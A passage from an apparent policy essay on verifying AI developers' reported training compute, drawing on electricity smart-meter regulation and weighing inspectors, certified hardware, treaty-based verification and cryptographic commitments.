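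The law is therefore at least as big an obstacle. AI law lets developers report compute without a meter, just as electricity law let companies collect readings without cryptographic protection. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check developers' figures.

**Remaining trust** is a much bigger obstacle for compute than for household meters. It played no documented part in the decisions about household meters, whose manufacturers and operators were subject to national law. Rival states may disagree entirely over whether the meter is genuine, which a valid proof about its readings doesn't settle.

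Privacy is a greater concern for AI compute than for household electricity. Most households surveyed in Britain were willing to share half-hourly data, but AI developers treat details of their training runs as trade secrets, and governments may treat them as military secrets.

### The case for inspectors and certified hardware

Measures like the Dutch access rules or the certified German gateway might be enough for compute, particularly within one country. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing. A regulator could demand those records, keep them confidential and penalise false ones, as a tax authority does with accounts. Ansari considers billing records and physical inspections deployable now, but says on-chip metering still requires research. There are only a handful of large operators, so inspectors could visit all of them.

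Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument for treaties. They say that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't ready, but that more physical access can often take their place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty along these lines, under which the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Staff would have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks.

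Petrie and colleagues agree that a trusted third party would be ideal, because it could inspect everything and report only whether each side had complied. They doubt that the major powers could find one they all trusted. Criminal penalties may not reassure a state whose secrets have already reached a rival's intelligence service. Certified hardware has the same problem. German suppliers accept the gateway because they accept the German authority that certifies it, but there is no authority that both the United States and China accept.

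This objection is weaker within a single country, where a court can punish an inspector who leaks or a company that lies. The case for inspection is strong there, and a private protocol would have to offer something extra, such as a total across several cloud providers that doesn't require any of them to disclose its own figure to the others.

Inspections can also be combined with commitments. An inspector would still have to check that the meters are in place and untouched, but could leave with signed commitments instead of the readings, and so would carry no detailed record that could leak. The operator would later prove its monthly total and open the commitments for a few randomly chosen hours on site.
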